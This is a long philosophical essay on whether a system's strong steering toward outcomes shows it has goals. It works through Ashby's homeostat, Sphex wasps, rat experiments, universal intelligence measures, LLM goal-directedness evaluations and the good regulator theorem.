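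The machine has four units, each with a magnet that can swing to either side. It works like this:

1. Each unit sends out an electric current in proportion to how far its magnet is from the centre.
2. The current goes to the other three units and pushes on their magnets. Moving one magnet therefore disturbs the others, and their movements push back on the first.
3. Before a current reaches a magnet, it passes through components that set its strength and direction. With some settings, the pushes bring all four magnets back to the centre. With others, they reinforce one another and the magnets swing further and further out.
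4. A rotating switch in each unit selects one of 25 settings, whose values Ashby took from a table of random numbers. Four switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.
5. If a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to its next position. It moves again every two or three seconds until the magnet is back within the limit.

The angles of the magnets stand for what Ashby calls essential variables, such as body temperature, which an organism has to keep within limits to survive. He calls a system ultrastable if it changes its own settings whenever an essential variable goes outside its limits and keeps the first settings that work.

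In the simplest demonstration, a single unit's output fed back into itself. Ashby pushed the magnet aside and it returned to the centre. When he reversed the connection, the magnet moved past the limit, the switch moved, and the first new position happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed and the fourth worked. Any position with the right sign would work, so if half of them had it, the machine would need two tries on average, and four or more about one time in eight.

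In another demonstration, Ashby connected three units in a ring, with the first acting on the second, the second on the third, and the third on the first. He then reversed the effect of the second unit on the third. The magnets swung further and further from the center, the switches moved, and the machine became stable again with the effect of the first unit on the second also reversed. This second reversal compensated for his, though he had given the machine no information about which connection he had changed.

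The homeostat can also cope with a blocked means. After building it, Ashby tried some complications that he hadn't thought of while designing it. In one, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. This made the machine unstable, and it found new settings that worked. The new settings depended on the fibre, since the machine became unstable again when he removed the fibre.

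Ashby even trained the homeostat to move its second magnet in the opposite direction to its first. He moved the first magnet by hand, and if the second moved the same way, he punished the machine by forcing the third to an extreme position. He had to do this on the first two tests. On the third, the second magnet moved the opposite way, and it continued to do so afterwards.

The homeostat's target depends on where someone sets its limits, so it is retargetable too. Ashby imagined a mobile version with limits that would make it seek bright light. Battle (2015), in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, reports that simulations of such a robot worked, and describes a physical one that has to adapt to stay near a lamp.

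The homeostat therefore passes all three tests. Principia Cybernetica Web's encyclopedia entry *Homeostat* says we may interpret the values the machine maintains as a goal, while Ashby writes of its "aim" in quotation marks. But the machine does not understand its situation. Its relay closes the same way whether the cause is a reversed wire, a glass fibre or Ashby's hand, and the switch then moves to whatever position comes next.

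### How far blind search can go

The obvious objection is that the homeostat only stumbles on new means, whereas Romeo doesn't reach Juliet's garden by running about at random. Ashby accepts that the homeostat stumbles. He defines trial and error as a process in which each trial is merely different from the one before, not better. The homeostat also doesn't remember its successes. If it adapts to one environment and then to another, it has to start again from nothing when Ashby returns it to the first.

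But people with goals sometimes search blindly too. Someone with twenty unlabelled keys will try them one after another, and she clearly wants to open the door. The reply would be stronger if blind search couldn't produce impressive flexibility.

Ashby calculated how many trials a system needs to find settings that work. Suppose it has n two-way switches, and only one of the 2ⁿ combinations is right. If the system tries combinations at random and learns only whether the whole combination is right, it needs 2ⁿ trials on average. If it can tell when a single switch is right and leave that one alone while it works on the next, each switch takes two tries on average, so the total is 2n.

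| Switches | Average trials if all must be right at once | Average trials if fixed one by one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 80 |

At one trial every three seconds, the system would need about 36 days to set twenty switches if they all had to be right at once, and two minutes if it could set them one by one. Forty switches would take about 100,000 years and four minutes, respectively. If the system could work on all the switches at the same time and keep each one that came out right, it would set twenty in about six rounds.

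Ashby's example has a thousand variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any given second. The average wait for all of them to become stable in the same second is about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If they can become stable one after another, his formula gives 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. (He wrote 8 minutes, apparently by mistake.) He concluded that a brain couldn't be one enormous homeostat, because an infant would then have to acquire all its adult skills at once and "would wait for ever". A brain must be able to adapt in parts that are at least partly independent.

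So the reply about blindness works for some problems. If a system found the only working combination of forty switches in a few minutes, with no feedback along the way about which switches were right, its search almost certainly wasn't blind. But blind search can finish very quickly if the problem is small or can be solved in separate parts. It is also quick if many combinations work, which is partly why the homeostat needed so few tries in Ashby's demonstrations.

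An observer therefore can't learn much about a system from the number of trials it needs without knowing how the problem divides. Ashby points out that crystals also form in stages. Billions of molecules would never fall into place all at once, but each can join when it happens to arrive at the right angle. This process produces a very orderly result without a control loop or any understanding of what a crystal should look like.

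### Acting because of the effects

Kenton and colleagues propose a more precise version of the reversal test, in which agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, because its size doesn't depend on whether it stops the water.

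Kenton and colleagues apply this to a thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They think simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them, which agrees with the earlier suggestion that the thermostat's goal belongs to an engineer or householder. They say much the same about AI systems trained by reward. What such a system has learned usually stops adapting when training ends, so the agent is the training process as a whole.

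Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, these figures change places. A mouse that learned this and began to choose left would be responding to a change in what its choices do, as the homeostat does when Ashby reverses a connection.

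Kenton and colleagues then add a way to distinguish means from ends. To find out whether the mouse values being on the right-hand square for its own sake, the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, and lets the mouse learn this. If changes in the ice no longer affect what the mouse does, its position was only a means to the cheese.

This could solve part of the location claim's problem. The saver, for example, steers very strongly towards her desk. Suppose her employer starts paying her the same wherever she works. If she used to take a bus whenever the trains were cancelled, but now stays at home, being at her desk was a means. That conclusion doesn't depend on how reliably she got there before. But this wouldn't help with blood acidity, because an experimenter can't break the link between blood acidity and what it serves.

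The homeostat seems to be an agent by the informal version of this definition, because it changes its behaviour when the effect of its outputs changes. The formal version also requires a system's behaviour to stop responding to changes elsewhere if its actions no longer affect anything. For instance, the mouse's behaviour shouldn't depend on where the cheese is if the mouse can't affect where it ends up itself.

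The homeostat would probably fail this requirement. Suppose Ashby had disconnected the single unit's output and then held its magnet past 45°. No setting could have moved the magnet back, but the relay would still have closed, and the switch would have kept cycling through its 25 positions. If he had left the magnet alone, the switch would have stayed where it was. So the unit's settings would respond to what happened to the magnet even when they had no effect on it.

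This distinguishes the homeostat from an ideal decision-maker, but less clearly from people. Someone whose television remote has a flat battery will often press the buttons harder and then try other buttons, none of which can work. Kenton and colleagues' proof for their method assumes that agents always choose the best available policy and never switch between equally good ones for no reason, and few animals would meet those conditions.

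An engineer could also work around the requirement. Suppose the single-unit machine had a counter that started the switch in the first position on every run and, after 25 failures, returned it there and stopped. The machine would still find a working setting when its output was connected, but with the output disconnected, the switch would always end up in the first position, whatever anyone did to the magnet. The machine would then pass, at least in this simple case, even though the counter hadn't given it any understanding of magnets.

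It is also hard to say what counts as a change of behaviour. Ashby notes that if we include the positions of the four switches when describing the homeostat, it follows one permanent rule, just as an automatic pilot does. It seems to change its behaviour only if we watch the magnets and leave out the switches. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* made a similar point about the ordinary thermostat. Kenton and colleagues deal with this by separating the variables in a system from the mechanisms that determine how those variables depend on one another. It is natural to treat the mouse's choice as a variable and its habit of choosing as a mechanism, but for an unfamiliar machine the observer has to decide what to treat as a variable and what to treat as a mechanism.

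### A pond animal and some wasps

Ashby thought that living things adapt much as the homeostat does. One of his examples is Stentor, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached inside a tube. The biologist Herbert Jennings released a cloud of fine coloured grains into the water around a Stentor. At first it took them in. Then it bent to one side, and when more grains came, it briefly reversed the beating of the tiny hairs that draw in water. When that failed, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. When it came out and met the grains again, it contracted immediately instead of bending first. After ten or fifteen minutes of this, it broke loose and swam away to make a new tube.

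A single cell therefore has several ways to escape an irritation, and tries another when one fails. In Jennings's account they come in a fairly regular order, so they may be more like a series of backup heaters than a search. Still, the Stentor reacted differently to a second cloud of grains just like the first, so something in it had changed. On James's test, it looks more like Romeo, who finds another way to Juliet when a wall blocks him, than like iron filings, which stay pressed against the card between them and the magnet.

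Digger wasps have a much worse reputation for flexibility. A female Sphex wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone, comes out, and pulls the cricket inside. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported that he had moved the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was in her burrow. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance, and went in alone again. Fabre did this forty times with the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

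Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces how philosophers and cognitive scientists came to use this as a standard example of mindless behaviour. They took it from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who left out half of what Fabre had found. Every wasp Fabre tested in the first colony behaved in the same way. But in a second colony, after two or three repetitions, a wasp dragged the cricket straight into the burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day Fabre tested wasps in a third place, and they were fooled every time.

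Wooldridge's likely source, a popular biology book of 1931, also mentions that when George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the experiment with an American Sphex, the wasp took her prey straight in after they had moved it several times. Keijzer found that many wasps in later studies also stopped repeating themselves after a few trials, and that some had practical reasons for going back to look.

Judging by this experiment alone, we would have to conclude that wasps in Fabre's second colony had a goal and wasps of the same species in the other two didn't. The If Anyone Builds It supplement says that such a large mental gap between them would be strange. It suggests that the wasps that adapted may have had slightly less rigid rules, or that the others may have been generally flexible but had a glitch in one unusual situation. Failing a test of flexibility is therefore weak evidence that an animal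 has no goals, because the experimenter may have tested the one inflexible part of its behaviour.

Passing the test isn't conclusive either. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a wasp that breaks the pattern behaves as though she can learn from experience and has invented a solution to her problem. But her routine at the burrow has only a few steps. If she solved the problem as a homeostat would, by skipping a step at random whenever things went wrong, she might well skip the inspection within two or three trials.

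### What rats do when the reward changes

It is hard to design an experiment that a homeostat couldn't pass. The psychologist O. H. Mowrer put rats in a box and gave them electric shocks through its metal grille floor. Pressing a pedal stopped the shocks. At first a rat would jump, squeal, bite the grille and thrash about until it happened to hit the pedal. After ten trials, it would usually go straight to the pedal. The rat seems to press the pedal in order to stop the shocks. But Ashby argues that an ultrastable machine would go through the same changes, trying one response after another while the shocks lasted and keeping whichever one it was making when they stopped.

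Ashby also describes an experiment on dogs by Elmer Culler and colleagues that changed what the animal's action achieved. At first, the experimenters sounded a tone and shocked the dog's leg whatever it did. The dog soon began to struggle and pull back its leg at the tone. Then they changed the rule so that raising the foot prevented the shock, and the struggling soon narrowed to a precise lift of the leg. The dog's behaviour clearly depended on what the movement did, but again the dog could have discovered this by trial and error.

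A better experiment, called outcome devaluation, changes how much an animal wants a result before letting it act again. A rat first learns to press a lever for a certain food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter lets it eat the food and gives it an injection that makes it ill, so that it comes to dislike the food. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing produces nothing, so the rat can't learn during the test that the lever brings something unpleasant. If it presses because it expects the food and wants it, it should press less than a rat that still likes the food. If the lever merely sets off a habit, both should press about equally often.

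After moderate training, rats usually press a lever less for a food that has made them ill, even though pressing the lever has never made them ill. Neither a thermostat nor a homeostat does anything comparable. The homeostat changes its settings only after a magnet has crossed a limit, so it can't respond to a bad result until it has happened. Ashby imagines attaching a powerful spring that would drag the magnets away from the centre if the machine ever passed through a certain state. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that state, however often the spring had dragged the magnets away before.

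After very long training on a single lever, however, rats often keep pressing for food they would no longer eat. By then they usually press quickly and reliably. Such a rat's score on a test of how strongly it steers towards getting the food would have risen with practice, while its pressing came to depend less on whether it wanted the food.

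## Does requiring success in many environments exclude simple control loops?

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food can also learn its way through a maze, swim to a platform and build a nest, whereas a thermostat can only switch heating and cooling on and off. A defender of the steering test could therefore say that strong steering shows a system has goals only if the system can reach ends in many different environments.

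The review that called Flint's optimizing systems attractors proposes a similar requirement. It defines agency as optimization plus learning, which means an agent can steer any universe in some class without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The reviewer wanted to separate AI from bacteria and runaway global warming, which also optimize in Flint's sense but require very different precautions.

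Yudkowsky had a similar idea in 2008. *Measuring Optimization Power* ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and he told a commenter that he didn't equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary domain. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can learn to build either by watching them.

The word "efficient" matters too. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, Yudkowsky's next post covers dividing optimization power by either the resources a system needs or the amount of earlier optimization that went into making it. Dividing by earlier optimization counts the engineer's work against the thermostat, which seems fair, but it also counts hundreds of millions of years of natural selection against the rat. Dividing by resources is difficult because, as a comment on *Economic Definition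 of Intelligence* points out, what counts as a resource depends on the ultimate goal. A hiker's effort is a resource she spends if she wants to reach the summit, but not if she came for the exercise, so an observer who doesn't yet know the goal can't do the division.

Even without the word "efficient", requiring success in many environments does not clearly exclude thermostats. A thermostat will keep a bungalow, a flat or a greenhouse warm without information about the type of building or the thickness of its walls. Engineers use feedback largely because it works without this information. The thermostat therefore already steers a class of environments, and to exclude it, a defender of the test has to say that the class is too narrow or that the thermostat doesn't learn.

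Requiring a system to learn doesn't exclude all control loops. Many industrial temperature controllers can tune themselves. When an operator connects one to a kiln, it turns the heat on and off a few times, measures how quickly the temperature responds, and sets the size of its later corrections accordingly. It would settle on different corrections if connected to a fish tank. The homeostat adapts even more. Neither is a much better candidate for having goals than a wall thermostat, so a defender of the test must require success in a wide range of environments.

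### Ten environments

Suppose an observer tests a thermostat, a chess engine and a rat in ten equally weighted environments. The success rates here are invented.

| Environment | Thermostat | Chess engine | Rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a room at 20°C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Keep a water tank at one level | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep a train at one speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win at chess | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Find food in a maze | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
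| Find it again after the maze changes | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Avoid a food that causes illness | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Escape an electric shock | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Find a platform in a pool | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Build a nest | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Average** | **0.09** | **0.10** | **0.54** |

The rat scores six times as high as the thermostat, as the defender hoped, but the chess engine barely beats the thermostat. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks, since rats are good at six of the ten. If the ten environments were buildings to keep warm, the thermostat would average about 0.9 and the chess engine would score zero. If they were chess positions, the chess engine would get the maximum score.

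### Every environment at once

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoid choosing ten environments by including every environment that a computer program could describe. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

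- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward in response.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, written for some chosen computer called the reference machine.
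- Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum.

Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

Adding up scores from so many environments also makes the total less sensitive to luck. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it otherwise. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player has learned to say yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no and live. Judged by this game alone, the dim player steers better, but the sensible one would do better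 in most games.

Legg and Hutter conclude that IBM's Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence. It plays superb chess, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so their measure gives it little weight, and Deep Blue does badly everywhere else. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, follows the table 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise.

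The thermostat may do surprisingly well by this standard. Suppose the shortest description of a room that needs heating takes 100 bits, and the shortest description of chess with an opponent takes 1,000. A warm room then counts 2^900 (about 10^271) times as much as a won game of chess. The thermostat could easily outrank Deep Blue, which is a problem for anyone who adopted the requirement to exclude thermostats.

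The obvious response is to change the weights, but any choice of weights affects which agent scores highest, and the weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that even changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines. K also can't be computed exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a program can keep getting closer to the answer without ever being sure of it, which makes a practical test hard to build.

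For a test of goals, the reward is a bigger problem than the weights. Legg and Hutter needed a way to tell any agent what to aim for, even a dog or cat that wouldn't understand instructions, so they had the environment send a signal of how well the agent is doing. The goal is part of the environment, and the formula assumes that the agent pursues it. If the woman saving for a house had to play thousands of games for tokens she didn't want, she would probably stop trying and might score no better than a thermostat, but she would still want the house.

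### Looking for the goal that generalizes

Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, starts from what a system does instead of handing it a goal. In *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, a goal is a rule that picks out certain states in each environment as the ones to reach. Shimi considers every possible goal, within a limit on complexity, and asks how well the system's behaviour fits each one. Part of the answer is what he calls the generalization factor:

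generalization = average of (1 if the system reaches the goal, 0 if it doesn't, minus the goal's triviality)

The average covers all environments and all starting states from which the goal is reachable. A goal's triviality is higher if random actions would soon reach it. If a system reaches a goal in nine cases out of ten and the goal's triviality is always 0.05, the system's generalization is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. The goal of being in some state or other scores zero, because any system reaches it in every case but random actions do too, so its triviality is 1. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't correct for triviality, so even a rock gets the maximum score in an environment that always gives the maximum reward.

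Shimi's limit on complexity could exclude the thermostat by itself. He considers only goals simpler than the system's own program, because he doesn't want "wherever the system ends up" to count as a goal, and describing that goal would take a more complex program than the system's. The limit is sensible for a chess engine, because "checkmate the opponent" is much simpler than the engine. But a thermostat's program is about as short as any description of what it achieves, so a few bits either way would decide whether it could have a goal. In Orseau and colleagues' calculation, the thermostat's status also depended on a similarly small difference.

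Shimi also tentatively suggests a rule that bears on the location claim. If one goal generalizes about twice as well as any other, an observer should treat it as the system's goal, and if none does, the system has no clear goal. This rule would often favour the saver's means, the deposit, over the house. She can't buy the house without the deposit, so she reaches the deposit in every environment where she reaches the house, and also in some where the sale falls through. The correction for triviality helps the house a little, because random spending is less likely to end in a house than in a healthy bank balance. But if random spending would almost never produce either, the correction is too small to matter, and the deposit scores higher or the two are nearly tied.

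A commenter objected that Shimi's formulas were ad hoc. Part of his scheme measures how well a goal explains a system's actions, using a function that gives the value of each action. Adding the same constant to every value changes the result, even though the goal is the same because the differences between the values haven't changed. The commenter concluded that the formulas were proxies that would fail in unusual cases, and Shimi came to agree.

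### The portable thermostat

Dennett remarks that a thermostat's mechanism could instead regulate a water tank or the speed of a train, which makes the thermostat look more versatile. The mechanism would need only a different sensor and a different output. If the observer allowed an owner to make these changes, the thermostat could score 0.9 in each of the first three environments in the table. Its average would rise from 0.09 to 0.27, nearly three times the chess engine's average.

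The control unit is this portable because it represents so little. Nothing in it determines whether it regulates heat or water. Dennett's enriched thermostat, which has eyes and knows geography, would be harder to reuse because it would in effect detect that it had been connected to a train. Counting rewiring would therefore favor internally simpler systems, such as a bare switch, which is more portable than any thermostat.

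There is good reason not to count rewiring as the thermostat's own generality. The owner finds out that the tank needs regulating, chooses a float to measure the water and connects a pump, while the thermostat does the same thing as before. Flint has a similar worry about his vase-moving robot, since typing a new location into its memory arguably means testing a slightly different robot on each task.

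But people also depend on others for much of their generality. Someone who learned to drive from an instructor might never have learned without one. The difference seems to be that the instructor teaches through the pupil's eyes and ears, and the pupil turns a few hours of advice into an ability to drive on roads neither of them has seen. An observer can apply this distinction by changing only the system's surroundings, and a thermostat simply placed beside a water tank does nothing useful.

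Another description of the rewired thermostat is less helpful to the defender. In *Locality of goals*, Shimi asks how far from a system you would have to look to check whether its goal had been achieved, and calls a goal more local if that distance is smaller. To check that a sensor reads 23, you only need to look at the sensor. To check that a room is at 23°C, you have to look around the room, and to check that nobody is dying of cancer, you have to look at the whole world. Shimi takes Dennett's example to show that a thermostat's goal concerns only its sensor.

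If a thermostat's goal is to keep its reading at the set point, it pursues the same goal in a room, a tank and a train, and achieves it in all three. That goal therefore generalizes better than keeping a room warm. To exclude thermostats, a defender of the test would have to require success in many environments and also a goal that concerns things far enough beyond the sensor.

That requirement would exclude too much. Shimi's own examples include a very depressed person who wants only to feel good. This goal concerns nothing outside the person, but it is certainly a goal. Distance is also hard to define. A commenter points out that if someone moved the room to the other side of the continent, or divided it into four pieces and put each in a different galaxy, the thermostat's supposedly nearby goal would be very far away. And caring about one vase on the far side of the galaxy counts as no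 more local than caring about everything in between. The same commenter doubts that people differ in kind from thermostats here, since a person can also judge whether she has succeeded only by her senses and memory. That seems to confuse what she wants with how she checks it. Someone who wants her children to be safe would not usually accept a pill that made her believe they were.

### Specialists

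The snail kite, a bird of prey, eats almost nothing but apple snails. It searches a marsh for them, snatches them from the water and pulls them out of their shells with its hooked beak. Without snails it would probably starve, even with plenty of other food around. It would do badly on a test that required success in many environments, but it clearly seems to be trying to get the snails.

A chess engine is a more disputed case, but a better candidate for having goals than a thermostat. Dennett says in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that predicting a chess computer's moves from its physics would be pointless and enormously laborious. Assuming that the computer will play a good move is much easier. Yet the chess engine averages 0.10 in the table and the thermostat 0.09.

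A defender could reasonably reply that the engine has mastered an enormous number of environments, because each position on the board counts as a new one. By the same count, each combination of indoor temperature, outdoor temperature and open windows is a new environment for the thermostat. The difference is that one short rule covers everything the thermostat does, and there is no such rule about pieces and squares for the engine.

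Bennett looks for this difference when he asks whether a goal unites episodes that otherwise have little in common, and his condition doesn't depend on how many domains a system has mastered. He also allows for mistakes, because the animal's situation only has to seem to the animal like one in which it could get food. So a kite that grabs an empty shell may still be after a snail. A kite that eats only snails could meet Bennett's condition, and so could an engine that plays only chess. The thermostat and the sea creature with the tentacles both fail it.

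If Bennett is right, the defender wants variety in how a system reaches one end, and the number of different ends it can reach is a separate matter. Breadth might still be indirect evidence of goals, since according to one theorem, sufficiently general agents must have a model of their world. But a lack of breadth is poor evidence against goals, because a system that fails in most environments may still have goals in the few where it succeeds.

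Breadth may not be a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, argues that we can't infer that an AI that excels at one type of task is good at others, or that one that fails an easy task lacks outstanding general intelligence. If abilities are this uneven, a system's average depends heavily on which ones the observer tests.

Yudkowsky, like Legg and Hutter, was defining intelligence, which is partly why their proposals work so badly as tests for goals. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, how well a system steers doesn't determine where it steers. It would be strange if a system had to steer well in many environments before it could steer towards anything. Someone who moves to a country where she can't speak the language still wants things as much as before, even though she is less able to get them.

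### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to measure the pursuit of a goal separately from the ability to reach it. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

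Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, and choosing at random gives an average of 15 cm. One model measures blocks well enough to average 17 cm but averages only 16.5 cm. It achieves 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm gain over random choice, so it scores 0.75. A second model is worse at measuring and could average only 16 cm, but it reaches that average, so it gets a perfect score of 1 even though its towers are shorter.

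To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of a task separately and then simulated how it would do if it performed as well on every part of the whole task. They used four tasks with three, four or five simulated blocks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest two-block tower, using a measuring tool whose typical error is a tenth of the block's height.
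- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- **Plan and execute:** build those towers too, although a fifth of the moves go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupts.
- **Combined:** do all this without being told the heights.

They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Averaging nine measurements would have cut the typical error to a third of that from a single measurement. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should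 probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, although no block was taller than that.

The results separate ability from effort quite well. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers when that was the whole task, but no better than the other models at the longer task that included it, so they got lower scores for goal-directedness. No model did the longer task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high for goal-directedness on it. The order of the models was roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests the measure reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on information gathering, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

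The models all date from early 2025 or before, and the tasks involve at most five blocks, so the rankings matter less than the method. But the method has some gaps. A low score could mean that a model can't combine the steps, though judging from the logs, the models nearly always seem to have understood what to do. Everitt and colleagues also tested only how far each model pursued the goal in its instructions. A model trained to keep its answers short might have stopped measuring because it was pursuing brevity instead.

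A later experiment shows how easily an observer could mistake lack of ability for lack of a goal. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square in grids that ranged from 7 to 15 squares on a side and from completely open to maze-like. The model chose the best move less often as the grids got larger and more cluttered, but its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. We would expect this pattern if the model kept the same goal but was less able to reach it in harder grids.

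They also found a failure that the task's difficulty doesn't explain. In the version with a useless key and no door, 75% of the model's wrong moves took it towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key. In an average over environments, this failure would look like slightly lower ability.

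Separating effort from ability is the right way to treat the snail kite, which uses all its abilities to get snails, but this separation no longer excludes the thermostat. A thermostat that switches correctly every time keeps the room as warm as anything with its abilities could, so it would score 1, higher than most of the language models. It would get no score at chess, because the best it could do is no better than random and the formula would divide zero by zero. Its failure at chess would then count as a lack of ability and wouldn't lower its score for heating.

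## Does requiring an internal model or search exclude simple control loops?

Suppose a thermostat is set to keep a house between 70°F and 74°F, but its thermometer sticks at 67°F. The thermostat turns on the heating and leaves it on, even when the house reaches 90°F. A person in the house would have realized long before then that something was wrong. But as the If Anyone Builds It supplement points out, the thermostat never reacts with surprise, because nothing in it predicts what the heater will do.

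A system that made predictions could notice the fault. If the heating normally adds 2°F an hour, the system would expect a reading of 73°F after three hours. The reading would still be 67°F, and the 6°F gap would indicate that the thermometer, the heater or the prediction was wrong.

A defender of the steering test can therefore say that strong steering shows a system has goals only if the system steers by an internal model. The supplement compares a driver who has memorized a list of turns with one who has learned the street map and can plan trips she has never made. The thermostat is like the first driver, who can make only the one trip she memorized.

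Unfortunately, people mean very different things by a model. Even in AI research, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the meaning of "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous. The defender could be asking for any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

- **Tracking:** some state of the system varies with the state of the world.
- **Reproducing disturbances:** a part of the system behaves like whatever keeps pushing it off target.
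- **Predicting:** the system can work out what would happen if it did something it hasn't done.
- **Searching:** the system compares possible actions and picks the one that scores best on an explicit objective.

### Metal strips, steam engines and doorstops

The thermostat easily meets the tracking requirement, because its metal strip bends as the house warms. The defender could reply that the strip only varies with the temperature and doesn't represent it. Philosophers have had this argument about the Watt governor, a spindle turned by a steam engine that carries two hinged arms with heavy balls at their ends. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine down.

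In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the governor controls the engine's speed without representing it. He said the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine continuously affect each other, and the equations for this explain everything the governor does. William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, because it carries information about the speed that the valve uses.

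Van Gelder and Bechtel agree about how the governor works but disagree about what counts as a representation. If Bechtel is right, tracking a quantity is enough, so governors and thermostats have internal models. Van Gelder's view excludes them, but he offered the governor as an illustration of how minds might work, so his argument could imply that people lack representations too.

Adding that a representation must be capable of error doesn't exclude simple control loops. A thermostat's thermometer can be wrong too, as when it reads 67°F in a house at 90°F.

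*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* proves that anything that keeps a situation within acceptable limits has a model in a weak sense, because an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. The observer starts with a set of combined states of the device and its surroundings from which the situation always stays within those limits. When the device is in a particular state, the observer interprets it as believing that the surroundings are in one of the states paired with that device state in the set. For example, if a thermostat's heating is on, the belief might be that the house is between 69°F and 70°F.

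A doorstop can also be described as having a model. It has only one state, so its belief never changes, and the paper calls such a model trivial. A detective is at the other extreme because her beliefs change with every clue. The thermostat is somewhere in between, but the paper has no measure of triviality that would show where.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that anyone who wants to regulate a system well has to model it, and that the brain must therefore model its surroundings. (Ashby also built the homeostat.) If they were right, a good thermostat would already have a model, so requiring one wouldn't exclude it.

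In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system's state and a regulator's action together determine an outcome. A regulator is most successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. They proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to a given state of the system with the same action.

For the proof, suppose a regulator usually heats a cold house but sometimes cools it, leaving the house comfortable 95% of the time and freezing 5% of the time. The entropy of the outcome is 0.29 bits. Cooling the cold house less often would make the outcome more predictable and lower the entropy. So a regulator that minimizes the entropy can't mix actions that lead to different outcomes. It might still switch at random between two equally good heaters, but a simpler regulator would always use the same one.

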